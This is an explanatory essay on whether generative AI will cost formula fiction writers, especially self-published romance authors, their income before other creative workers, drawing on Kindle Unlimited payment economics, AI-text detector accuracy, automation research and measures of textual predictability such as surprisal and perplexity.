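# Generative AI and formula writing: whether predictable creative work is replaced first

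## Formula fiction, its market and the machines that now write it

Formula fiction follows a pattern of plot, character and ending that its readers expect. Romances that end happily are the clearest example, and many thrillers and detective stories come close. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to generate such stories. A common forecast is that formula writers will lose work before other creative workers do, because work that follows a pattern is easy to copy. If they do lose income first, the reason may instead be their market, which costs almost nothing to enter and where readers often know little about an author beyond a pen name.

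Genre fiction is the wider term, covering whatever publishers and shops sort by type: romance, mystery, thriller, fantasy, science fiction, horror. A fantasy novel can end in triumph or in ruin, but the plot of a category romance is much more fixed. Category romances are the short novels that publishers such as Harlequin bring out every month in named lines, each with its own length (often about 50,000 words), level of sexual detail and kind of hero or setting. Two people meet early on, and the attraction between them is the main plot. Something keeps them apart, perhaps an old betrayal or a fight over a family business. Late in the book the relationship seems to be over, but then one or both of them give way, and the story ends with the couple together and likely to stay together. The author can change nearly everything else, but if the hero dies in the last chapter, the book isn't what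 its buyers paid for, however good it is.

Readers of formula fiction tend to read a lot of it. They come back for the same tropes (stock situations, such as enemies who fall in love), as Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues note in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026). Because readers know how the story will end, a book by an unknown author is a fairly safe purchase, and the books are short and cheap. A reader who finishes two a week needs about a hundred a year, far more than any one novelist can write without AI, which leaves room for new authors. Romance is also a large part of the trade. Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled self-published genre fiction on Amazon roughly in proportion to new releases, and about 60% of their sample was some kind of romance.

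### How a self-published novelist earns

According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, about 84% of the 4.17 million titles registered in the United States in 2025 were self-published. Most self-published books come out through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) puts Amazon's share of the world ebook market at over two thirds.

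The service is free, and no editor has to approve the book. Amazon's *Earn more with us*, a page for prospective authors, gives the example of an ebook priced at $2.99. A 70% royalty comes to $2.09, Amazon deducts 30 cents for delivering the file, and the author keeps $1.79. The 70% rate applies to prices between $2.99 and $12.99, according to Amazon's *eBook List Price Requirements*. At 99 cents the author gets 35%, or about 35 cents a copy.

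Much of a book's chance of being found depends on its sales rank. Amazon updates ranks at least once a day and gives more weight to recent activity. A new release that sells well for a week climbs its category's list, where more people see it and some buy it. When a book stops selling, it drops down the list. Each list shows a hundred titles however many are competing, which gives authors a reason to publish often.

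The other income comes from Kindle Unlimited, a reading subscription that costs $11.99 a month in the United States. Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 but kept its rules and price (McNeal, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*, 2026). Research on the book market still uses the old name. Subscribers can borrow up to 20 titles at a time from a catalogue that Amazon put at more than 4 million. Authors who include a book in the catalogue may not sell its digital edition anywhere else.

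Amazon pays these authors out of a shared fund. According to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, each author's payment depends on their share of all the pages subscribers read that month. Only a subscriber's first reading of a page counts, and Amazon sets the size of the fund. Written Word Media, a marketing company for authors, recorded a fund of $58.1 million for June 2025 and a rate of $0.0043 a page. At that rate, an author earned about $1.29 when a subscriber finished a 300-page novel and about four cents when a subscriber stopped after ten pages.

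In a hypothetical subscription service, four authors with one romance each share a monthly fund of $1,000 according to pages read. Subscribers read 200,000 pages a month, spread evenly across the books, so each page earns half a cent and each author gets $250. If the service adds a fifth romance that is just as popular, but subscribers spend no more time reading, each book gets 40,000 pages and earns $200.

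Suppose instead that the fifth book draws people into reading more, and the total rises to 250,000 pages. The first four authors still have 50,000 pages read each, but because the fund is the same size, a page now earns 0.4 cents and each author gets $200. Amazon would have to raise the fund to $1,250 to restore their original earnings. If one of the four wrote the fifth book, that author now earns $400 while the other three get $200 each. An author who writes faster therefore earns more, and part of that income comes from the other authors' share.

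The real fund does grow. Amazon reported that authors earned $67.0 million from the subscription in June 2026, about 15% more than Written Word Media's figure for a year earlier, if the two figures count the same thing. The supply of books, many of them partly AI-written, has been growing too.

### How a language model writes a novel

A language model is an AI system trained to predict the next piece of text. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, compares its prediction at each point with what actually comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more probable. Generating text means repeating the prediction. Given the words "She opened the door and saw her", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation: perhaps 8% to "husband", 6% to "mother", next to nothing to "trombone".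 The program draws one of these, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a piece of text and the bar means "given what came before".

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as a request for a small-town romance between a vet and her former husband. It steers the model's predictions without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a chosen set of texts. A model fine-tuned on one author's novels tends to produce that author's vocabulary and rhythms even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

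Early chatbots became inconsistent after a few pages, so anyone making a book with them had to request it scene by scene and fix the contradictions. The models of late 2026 can draft a whole novel in one run. The model turns a short premise into an outline and character notes, then writes the chapters in order, with the outline and earlier chapters as part of its input. Businesses now sell this to would-be authors, and Reimers and Waldfogel quote one that advertises a formatted, "human-level book in under 30 minutes". The advertised speed is easier to deliver than the human-level quality.

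### Exposure, substitution, dilution and crowding out

Arguments about AI and writers' livelihoods often slide between four different things. Exposure is the degree to which AI can do the tasks in a job. A novelist who spends her weeks outlining, drafting and writing back-cover copy has a highly exposed job, since a language model can do all of that, and she may still earn exactly what she earned in 2021. A list of jobs ranked by exposure is therefore not a list of who goes broke first. (Chakrabarty and colleagues use the word in another sense, for the share of a genre's catalogue that contains substantial AI text.)

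Suppose the same novelist used to pay an illustrator $400 for each cover but now generates her covers with an image model. Substitution occurs when, as here, a buyer uses AI output instead of work she would have paid a person to do. Someone has lost a particular sale, and one could in principle identify the buyer, the price and the illustrator.

Dilution is harder to see. It occurs when the number of competing works grows faster than demand, so each work earns less or becomes less visible. The four romance authors whose income dropped from $250 to $200 suffered it, although no subscriber preferred the new book to theirs. Human authors diluted one another's earnings long before 2022, but AI changes how many books a person can add in a year.

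Crowding out happens when human creators produce less, or leave, because AI output competes with theirs. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that the arrival of image generators lowered the output of artists already working in anime and manga styles. Dilution doesn't necessarily lead to crowding out, because an author who earns less per book may write more books to make up the difference. An increase in her releases would then not mean that she was better off.

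### AI detectors

Amazon doesn't tell buyers which books contain AI text, so researchers who want to count them have to work from the text itself. They use AI detectors, software that estimates whether a passage was written by AI. A detector can produce false positives, where it labels human writing as AI, and false negatives, where it labels AI writing as human. Most detectors give each passage a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a passage counts as AI. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

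Both Chakrabarty and colleagues and Reimers and Waldfogel used a commercial detector called Pangram. Its maker's own tests, reported in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), found about one false positive in 10,495 long pieces of human creative writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram independently in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages, 1,000 of them from novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram made no errors on the novel passages or their AI counterparts, but at a threshold Jabarian and Imas had tuned on the same passages. At a fixed middling threshold, across all kinds of text, it flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model.

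The novel result has a weakness. The human excerpts came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and some contained no full stops. Telling that sort of prose from a 2025 chatbot's is surely easier than telling a recent self-published romance from a chatbot's. Epoch AI, a research group, partly addressed this problem in a June 2026 test that used newer models and recent short fiction by established authors. To make the AI text harder to detect, it also showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram still caught nearly all the fiction, though it missed a quarter of the imitated scientific writing.

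Detectors do worst on text that a person wrote and a model then reworked. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts of this kind, and it missed between about a quarter and nearly half of them, depending on the field.

| Tested by | Text | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
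| Masrour and colleagues (the maker) | Creative writing | 0.01% | 0.23% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Novel excerpts | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Short fiction, plain prompt | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 |
| Epoch AI | Short fiction, imitating an author | same human passages | 1 of 99 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Scientific abstracts, rewritten by AI | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5% to 45.2% |

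Newer versions of Pangram are also more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text by mistake. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 produced no false positives and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. A Pangram count of AI books is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, especially where authors write their own drafts and have a model polish them.

Pangram splits a long text into windows and labels each one, so a whole book has many chances to be falsely flagged. Chakrabarty and colleagues put a book in their "no AI text" group only if none of its windows was flagged, and in their "substantial AI text" group if more than a quarter were. Suppose a human-written novel has 100 windows, each with an independent 0.04% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag is then about 4%, enough to exclude some human-written books from the "no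 AI text" group. The chance of 26 is negligible. Real errors may cluster if an author's style resembles a model's, but the "substantial" label is still much more trustworthy than a handful of flagged windows.

### Difference-in-differences

Even a perfect detector couldn't show what AI did to anyone's income, because incomes move for other reasons too. Economists often deal with this through a difference-in-differences comparison: they take the change in an affected group and subtract the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Say that a freelance site carries 1,000 copywriting jobs a month before a chatbot comes out and 700 afterwards. Jobs photographing weddings, which a chatbot can't do, go from 1,000 to 900. The estimated effect is

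(700 − 1,000) − (900 − 1,000) = −200

so the chatbot accounts for 200 of the 300 lost copywriting jobs, and whatever hit the whole site accounts for the rest.

This comparison assumes that, without the chatbot, the two kinds of job would have changed by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two moved together in the years before the chatbot. The comparison also fails if the effect spills over from one group to the other. If romance authors switch to fantasy to escape a crowded market, they make fantasy more crowded, and a study that used fantasy as its unaffected group would understate the damage to romance.

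Romance follows a formula more closely than literary fiction, but the two also differ in price, in how fast their authors publish and in how much of each is in Kindle Unlimited. If romance authors lost more than literary novelists after 2022, even a sound comparison would measure only the size of the gap, and any of these differences could have caused it.

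## The argument that easily copied work is work at risk

Spelled out, the argument that formula writers will lose work first needs four premises.

1. Language models reproduce best what is regular and plentiful in their training text.
2. Formula fiction is regular and plentiful.
3. Buyers accept the copy.
4. Demand does not grow enough to absorb the extra supply.
5. Therefore the makers of formula work lose most.

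Evidence about what models can write supports only part of the argument. Even if a model could write flawless romances, nobody would lose income if readers refused to buy them or bought them in addition to their usual books.

Premise 1 more or less follows from how models are trained. A scene that appears in ten thousand novels with small variations pushes a model's weights in roughly the same direction ten thousand times, while a device that one novelist used once barely changes them. The premise would be wrong if models wrote strange books as well as ordinary ones. It would also be in doubt if fine-tuning a model on a few books by a writer with an unusual style let it imitate that writer convincingly, because a rare style would then give writers no protection.

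A formula fixes the plot, but a language model predicts words, so Premise 2 is not true by definition, even though it sounds that way. Two novelists can follow the same outline and write very different sentences. Researchers can measure whether romances are easier to predict word by word than literary novels. If they are not, the premise would hold only for the outline.

Readers might accept a machine-written romance because they like it, or because they don't know a machine wrote it. Refunds, abandoned books and bad reviews would be evidence against premise 3, and so would a collapse in sales once shops labelled the books as machine-written. If labelling did cause such a collapse, formula writers would be at risk only while authorship stayed hidden.

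Premise 4 rests on arithmetic, since average earnings per book are total spending divided by the number of books. If the number of books doubles and readers spend 30% more, the average book earns 1.3 ÷ 2, or 65% of what it did. The premise fails if spending keeps pace with supply, as it does in some industries. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that a technology that lowers prices can raise employment when consumers respond by buying much more. Readers seem unlikely to do this with fiction, because a novel takes hours to read however cheap it is. But the average can mislead. If the number of books doubles, nobody reads the new ones and spending stays flat, average earnings halve even though established authors lose nothing.

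If all four premises hold, it follows only that formula writers lose something. The conclusion that they lose more than literary novelists also requires the market premises to hold more strongly for formula fiction. They may not, because literary readers might be just as accepting, or sales of literary novels might be even less able to grow.

### From routine tasks to exposed ones

The economic argument behind the forecast is older than language models. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers take over "routine" tasks, meaning those a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. They matched descriptions of American jobs with data on workers from 1960 to 1998 and found that routine work declined from the 1970s onwards,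 most in the industries that computerised fastest.

A task is routine in this sense if people can write down rules for doing it, whether or not it is dull or repetitive. Reading the handwriting on a personal cheque was nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down such rules. Autor and colleagues quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi on knowledge that people have but can't state. One of Polanyi's examples was that he had learned something from a poem that he hadn't learned from the rules of rhyme and prosody. Autor and colleagues also classed creativity as nonroutine.

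By Autor and colleagues' definition, writing a category romance was nonroutine too. An editor's guidelines could state the length, the setting and the ending, but no programmer in 2003 could have turned those guidelines into a novel. So the theory that seems to support the forecast originally implied that formula writers were as safe as any others. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues mentioned a possible exception, software that recognises patterns, such as neural networks, but added that it had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Language models are neural networks that learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

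In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) dropped the requirement for explicit rules. They argued that computers could take over almost any task, given enough data for pattern recognition, unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, social intelligence, or creative intelligence. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a classifier on those labels and nine features of each job, including the originality it demands. Applied to 702 occupations, the classifier put 47% of American employment in the high-risk group. It gave writers and authors, who weren't among the 70, a 3.8% probability of automation, the same as veterinarians.

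Frey and Osborne thought the hard part of automating creative work was defining what makes a new thing good clearly enough to put it into code, since programs could already produce endless new drawings or tunes. They doubted that anyone would manage this within a couple of decades. Such a definition turned out to be unnecessary, because a model trained on what people chose to write and publish learns a good deal of their taste from the examples.

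Their paper also contains a better reason to worry about formula writing than its score for writers suggests. Frey and Osborne noted that firms can get around a bottleneck by making a task vary less each time it is done, as builders do when they assemble parts of a house in a factory. A publisher does something similar when it fixes in advance the length, setting and ending of every novel in a romance line. Frey and Osborne didn't apply the point to fiction, and their scores couldn't have separated formula fiction from other writing because they treated writers and authors as a single occupation.

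By 2023 the ranking had reversed. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. On the paper's main measure, which gives half weight to tasks that would need extra software, human raters gave writers and authors 82.5%, second only to survey researchers. On a stricter measure, which counts only what a chatbot can do alone, poets, lyricists and creative writers came third with 68.8%, compared with about 14% for the average occupation.

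Frey and Osborne's 3.8% was the probability that machines could take over a writer's whole job, while the newer 82.5% is roughly the share of tasks that a writer could do much faster, so both could be right. Neither figure distinguishes formula fiction from any other kind, and poets, who rarely write to a commercial formula, ranked near the top for exposure. Across all occupations, exposure was higher where writing or programming mattered more and lower where science or critical thinking did. Exposure therefore seems to measure how much of a job consists of text much more than how predictable that text is.

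The definition of exposure also comes close to assuming premise 3 when applied to a novel. Eloundou and colleagues treated quality as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they had to guess what readers of fiction would mind. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize such measures more broadly for estimating whether automation is feasible while leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how fast anyone adopts it.

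### Novel-writing machines and the defence of formula

Writers had the idea long before economists did. In a 1946 essay, "The Prevention of Literature", George Orwell thought that people could probably find a way to write books by machinery, and he saw the beginnings of it in film, radio and cheap journalism. In his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), Julia looks after the motor of a novel-writing machine in the Fiction Department, where a section that makes pornography for the working class uses only six plots, which it swaps around. Another machine, the versificator, composes popular songs. Winston, the hero, overhears a woman singing one as she hangs out her washing and admits that she makes the rubbish sound almost pleasant.

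Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953) is closer to an economic argument. Adolph Knipe, an engineer whose own stories every magazine rejects, reasons that English grammar follows rules nearly as strict as those of mathematics. He builds a machine that applies these rules to write stories in each magazine's style. Then he offers established writers an income for life if they will stop writing and let him put their names on the machine's work. Within a year, at least half the novels and stories published in English come from his machine. But Knipe has to buy the writers' names, so even in Dahl's story copying the text isn't enough to take over the market.

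In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that studios and broadcasters, which they called the culture industry, made entertainment the way factories made cars, from interchangeable parts, with surface differences to make each product look individual. In their view, a viewer could tell from the start of a film how it would end and who would be punished. They worried that this entertainment taught audiences to put up with the world as it was. They did not consider writing machines or what would happen to scriptwriters' wages.

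Formula had its defenders too. John Cawelti's *Adventure, Mystery, and Romance* (1976) treats it as an art with skills of its own, such as bringing a stock character back to life or finding a twist that surprises the reader without breaking the pattern. Janice Radway went and asked readers. For *Reading the Romance* (1984) she gave questionnaires to 42 women in a Midwestern town, customers of the same bookseller, and interviewed some of them at length. They read romances partly to get time to themselves, away from the demands of husbands and children, and they were picky. They relied on the bookseller to steer them away from the bad ones, and they disliked books that kept to the plot but had a cruel hero or a foolish heroine. (Radway had doubts of her own about what the novels taught them about marriage.)

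If Cawelti and Radway are right, following the formula is the easy part of writing formula fiction. It places a book in the genre, but the other books there follow it too, so readers choose between them for other reasons. A model that has learned the formula may have learned only what the writers it competes with already know.

### Cheap to copy, worth little

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke to about 200 people at Dartmouth's engineering school, according to the school's report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024). She said some creative jobs might go, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". *AI could kill creative jobs* (Lake, 2024) ends the quotation there. *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong* (Elliott, 2024), a student's column criticizing her, includes her condition that the content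 is "not very high quality". After the criticism, Murati posted a clarification, which appears in 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO*. In it she distinguished "temporary creative tasks", such as writing online ads or making generic images, from work that adds lasting value to society.

Her remarks join two largely unrelated claims. The first is economic, that people who make easily copied work will earn less. The second is a value judgement, that easily copied work can't have been worth much. Suppose a reader would pay up to $5 for an evening with a good romance, and a flood of copies pushes the price down from $2.99 to 99 cents. At $2.99 the author gets a 70% royalty of $2.09, or $1.79 after Amazon's 30-cent delivery charge. At 99 cents the royalty is 35%, or about 35 cents, so the author's income per copy falls by 80%. Easy copying lowered the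 price the author could charge, but not the book's value to the reader, who enjoys it as much as before and saves $2.

The inference doesn't work in reverse either. An unreadable experimental novel may be very hard to predict and give no pleasure to anyone.

Elliott objected that OpenAI had built its models on the work of people in creative jobs. For romance, this objection is stronger than it might seem, since models have so much of it to learn from only because readers kept paying for it. Anyone who agrees with Adorno and Horkheimer that formula stories harm their audience has a reason to think little of them. But that reason is as good or as bad today as it was in 1947, and it isn't strengthened by the fact that a machine can now write the stories.

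### What British novelists expect

Many people in publishing share the forecast. In 2025 Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK and 74 industry insiders, such as commissioning editors and literary agents. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 66% of all respondents called romance authors "extremely threatened", while 61% said the same of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that respondents thought literary fiction was least at risk. Among the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their own work entirely.

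The genre figures are weak evidence about the market. They pool everyone who answered, including editors and agents rating the prospects of work they don't write. Someone who knew the romance trade well could have given the same answer as someone who merely looked down on it.

The novelists' reports of their own income deserve more weight. Some 39% said that generative AI had already reduced it. Part of this loss lay outside fiction. The Bookseller, the British trade magazine, quotes Collett saying that most authors can't live on their novels and depend on work such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up". A novelist whose copywriting client switched to a chatbot has lost work to AI, but this could happen as easily to a literary novelist as to a romance writer. Others blamed competition from AI-generated books, or had found books on Amazon under their names that they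 hadn't written. Such imitations depend on a shop that lets strangers publish under almost any name. The survey also had no unaffected group for comparison, so some authors may have blamed AI for a drop in sales that would have happened anyway.

The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the report, expected publishers to choose AI novels if they cost less to produce. She thought readers would probably buy the cheaper books, as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones. The comparison fits premises 3 and 4 together well, except that shoppers know which jumpers are machine-made.

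### Open markets as the rival explanation

Frey and Osborne returned to their forecast in 2023, and their comments support two different explanations. Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs", which fits the argument that formulaic work is more at risk. But in their new paper, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they also described creative jobs as less prone to automation, and warned that creative professionals might face more competition and lower wages because AI makes content easier to produce.

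Competition of this kind increases when more people can do the work, whether or not the work is predictable. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) model this process in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. In their model, AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires, so more people can enter it, and wages then depend on whether productivity gains outweigh the loss of scarcity.

Self-published fiction was unusually open to newcomers even before 2022. Authors could publish for free, without an editor and under pen names, and they were rewarded for releasing books often. Each of these conditions helps someone who generates fifty novels a year, and would help just as much if the novels were experimental.

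*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble in such a market. In a simplified version, n equally able creators compete for a total reward of 1, and a work of quality q costs q² to make. Each creator can expect 1/n on average, so none can afford to spend more than that, and average quality can't exceed 1/√n. That ceiling is a half with four creators and a tenth with a hundred, and quality keeps falling towards zero unless something stops people from entering. A rule that pays only a fixed number of top-ranked creators can stop them, since a newcomer may then have no prospect of a profit, but Kindle Unlimited pays for every page read, however low the book ranks. The calculation holds the cost of quality constant. AI may well lower that cost, in which case average quality needn't fall so far, but the reward per creator still shrinks as more people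 enter.

Readers bear a cost as well. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) the burden of searching through a platform is

Φ(D) = β ln(1 + ηD)

where D is the volume of AI output, and β and η set how much trouble it causes. The logarithm means that each further book adds a little less than the one before, but the total never stops growing. Whoever uploads a book ignores the bother it causes everyone else. An author whose work resembles nothing a model would produce is just as hard to find in the pile as an author of enemies-to-lovers romances.

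The two explanations therefore disagree about some kinds of fiction and agree about others.

| Kind of fiction | Expected loss if formula decides | Expected loss if the open market decides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published romance under a pen name | Large | Large |
| Category romance from a publisher with editors | Large | Small |
| Self-published experimental fiction | Small | Large |
| Literary novel from an established publisher | Small | Small |

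Self-published romance, the usual example, can't be used to separate the effect of formula from the effect of self-publishing. Category romance from a traditional publisher is more informative, unless the publisher starts generating the books itself, as Chevalier expects it to. Self-published experimental fiction would also be a good test, but so few people buy it that a fall in its sales would be hard to detect.

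Formula and open entry may also depend on each other, since a guaranteed happy ending helps make readers willing to try an unknown author. If so, nobody can say how much of the damage each one causes. Researchers can still compare genres that share a shop, a payment scheme and a habit of pen names but differ in how closely they follow a formula. If open entry is enough by itself to cause the damage, authors in the looser genres should be losing about as much as romance writers.

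## Four meanings of predictable, and how each is measured

Comparing romance with looser genres requires a way to measure how closely each follows a formula. People who call a romance predictable may mean any of four things.

- Predictable wording: a reader or a language model can often guess the next word.
- Predictable plot: the events come in a known order, such as meeting, separation and reunion.
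- Ease of specification: a short brief is enough to tell a maker what the buyer wants.
- Tolerance of variation: a near miss still serves the buyer.

Wording and plot are properties of the text, but ease of specification and tolerance also depend on the buyer. Someone who wants a book for a flight may accept nearly any thriller in the airport shop, while a fan who has read eight books of a series will accept only the ninth.

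### Surprisal and predictable wording

Researchers measure predictable wording with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to the word that actually came next:

s(wᵢ) = −ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A word the model gave a probability of 1 scores zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A text's score is the average over all its words.

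Suppose a sentence begins "Her heart" and continues with either "skipped a beat" or "filed a complaint". The scores below use invented probabilities for the two phrases.

| Continuation | Probability of each word | Surprisal of each word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| skipped a beat | 0.20, 0.95, 0.98 | 1.61, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.56 |
| filed a complaint | 0.0002, 0.40, 0.10 | 8.52, 0.92, 2.30 | 3.91 |

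Nearly all the surprisal of the stock phrase comes from "skipped", because the words after it are almost certain. In the fresh phrase, "filed" contributes the most, but "complaint" still adds 2.30, since the heart might have filed a lawsuit or a report.

Many papers give perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average surprisal. It comes to 1.75 for the stock phrase and 50 for the fresh one. On average, then, the model was as uncertain about the fresh phrase as if it had to pick among 50 equally likely words. (Real models score tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

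The score depends on the model as well as the text. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) warns that scales of surprisal differ between genres and between models, so a low score for romance might mean only that the model had trained on a lot of romance. Short texts also look unpredictable merely because they are short. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that the first few tokens of any story are hard to predict, because nothing has yet indicated what the story is about. One model wrote a story consisting only of the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. The opening might noticeably raise the average for a forty-word product description, though it hardly affects a novel's.

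High surprisal is also a poor guide to quality. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) imagines a novel in which two characters sit down to play word association and do nothing else until the last page. Every word is a shock, but the story gives no reason for any of them. The paper's proposed measure of creative quality is therefore a difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the average surprisal of the text, and H(X|Y) is the average surprisal that remains once the reader knows what the story requires. In the word-association novel, both are high and the difference is close to zero. The difference is larger for a good punchline, because it is hard to guess but fits everything that came before it.

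### Mysteries and predictable plots

Scores for individual words are a poor measure of how predictable a plot is, because even a surprising twist can be revealed in the plainest words. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the killer turns out to be the narrator, a doctor who has been helping the detective. If a reader thinks five suspects are equally likely, learning the answer gives her −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, of information. If Christie has misled her into giving the doctor a 1% chance, it gives her 4.6 nats.

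*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) measures this kind of surprise by using a language model to simulate a gullible reader, who takes clues at face value and names the most likely culprit as the story goes on. The surprise score is the share of the story during which the guess is wrong. It averaged 0.64 for ten of Christie's Hercule Poirot stories and 0.34 for nine of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories.

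A mystery also has to be solvable, at least in hindsight. Wagner and colleagues asked people to guess the culprits too, and subtracted the gullible reader's accuracy from theirs. A large difference means the clues helped an attentive reader while fooling a careless one. Christie scored 0.33 and Conan Doyle 0.07, although people guessed the culprits in only five Poirot and six Holmes stories. Both authors kept to the same sequence of crime, suspects, clues and revelation, so a plot can follow a formula closely and still be hard to guess, as a whodunit has to be.

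### Short briefs and near misses

Ease of specification and tolerance have no standard measures, but it is easy to imagine some. A publisher could send the same brief to ten writers and keep lengthening it until most of the results were acceptable. The longer the final brief, the harder the work would be to specify. A bookshop could measure tolerance by counting how many customers bought another novel when the one they wanted was out of stock, and were glad they had.

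Being easy to specify and having many acceptable results are related, because a buyer who will take anything needs only a short brief. But work can have either property without the other. "Museums in Lisbon that open on Mondays" is a complete brief, yet a guide with one wrong entry sends somebody across the city to a closed museum. Someone who wants a picture to make a hallway feel warmer can specify very little, but might be happy with any of a hundred prints.

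Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) offer some indirect evidence for novels. They examined ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and found that complex novels divide opinion while mainstream ones get more uniform reactions. If readers of mainstream fiction largely agree, a writer or a model can aim at one typical reader, which makes the work easier to specify. But readers who agree aren't necessarily tolerant. The romance readers Janice Radway studied, for instance, agreed in disliking books with a cruel hero.

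The table applies the four properties to five kinds of work. The entries are rough judgements.

| Work | Predictable wording | Predictable plot or order | A short brief is enough | A near miss serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with original banter | No | Yes | For the plot only | Depends on the reader |
| Mystery | Often | The form, not the solution | No | Not if the solution fails |
| Sonnet | No | The form, not the content | For the form only | Rarely |
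| Travel guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on facts |
| Product description | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

An editor can specify a romance's happy ending in one line of a brief, but can't explain in any brief how to make two people funny together. A flat copy will disappoint readers who came for the banter, though those who mainly wanted to see the couple reunited may not mind. Anyone can specify a sonnet's fourteen lines and rhyme scheme, and the result may be worthless as a poem, but almost any competent sonnet will do for a birthday card.

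A travel guide uses stock sentences in a standard order, but its buyers are among the least forgiving of errors because they act on the information in it. Only the product description has all four properties, though details such as the voltage must still be correct.

The argument that formula writers lose work first depends mostly on tolerance of variation. A novelist whose readers would accept no other author would lose no sales to copies, even if every sentence were predictable. Strange sentences wouldn't protect a novelist whose readers were happy with any strange book. Ease of specification also matters, because it lets someone who can't write a novel order one from a machine. Predictable wording and plot matter mainly when they make a work easier to specify or its readers more tolerant of variation, and a guaranteed ending probably does both.

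Tolerance depends partly on the market, which also brings this argument closer to its rival. A subscriber who pays nothing extra for each book loses only a few minutes by abandoning a bad one after ten pages. Someone who has paid $25 for a hardback loses that money too, and will probably choose more carefully. Readers could therefore be more tolerant of the same romance in Kindle Unlimited than in a bookshop.

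### Is genre fiction really more predictable?

The best evidence on wording covers older books. In *Perplexing Canon*, Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024) computed perplexity for 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They used two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and a third model of the same design that they trained only on news articles. Training on news ruled out low scores caused by a novel's presence in the training data. All three models ranked the novels in much the same order.

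| Group of novels | Average perplexity (news-trained model) |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers | 64.1 |
| Novels outside the canon | 67.9 |
| Novels listed for major prizes | 73.1 |
| Novels on syllabuses, in anthologies or in a classics series | 85.2 |

Surprisal is about 0.28 nats per token lower in bestsellers than in classics, which means the model gave a typical token in a bestseller roughly a third more probability than one in a classic. The difference is real, but the groups overlap a great deal, and bestsellers were only slightly more predictable than other novels outside the canon. Even the extremes reflect style more than plot. Charles Webb's *The Graduate*, which has very plain sentences and no standard romance plot, had the lowest perplexity, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* had the highest. *Nights with Uncle Remus* also scored high because its dialogue is spelled in heavy dialect,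 although it reads much like a collection of fairy tales.

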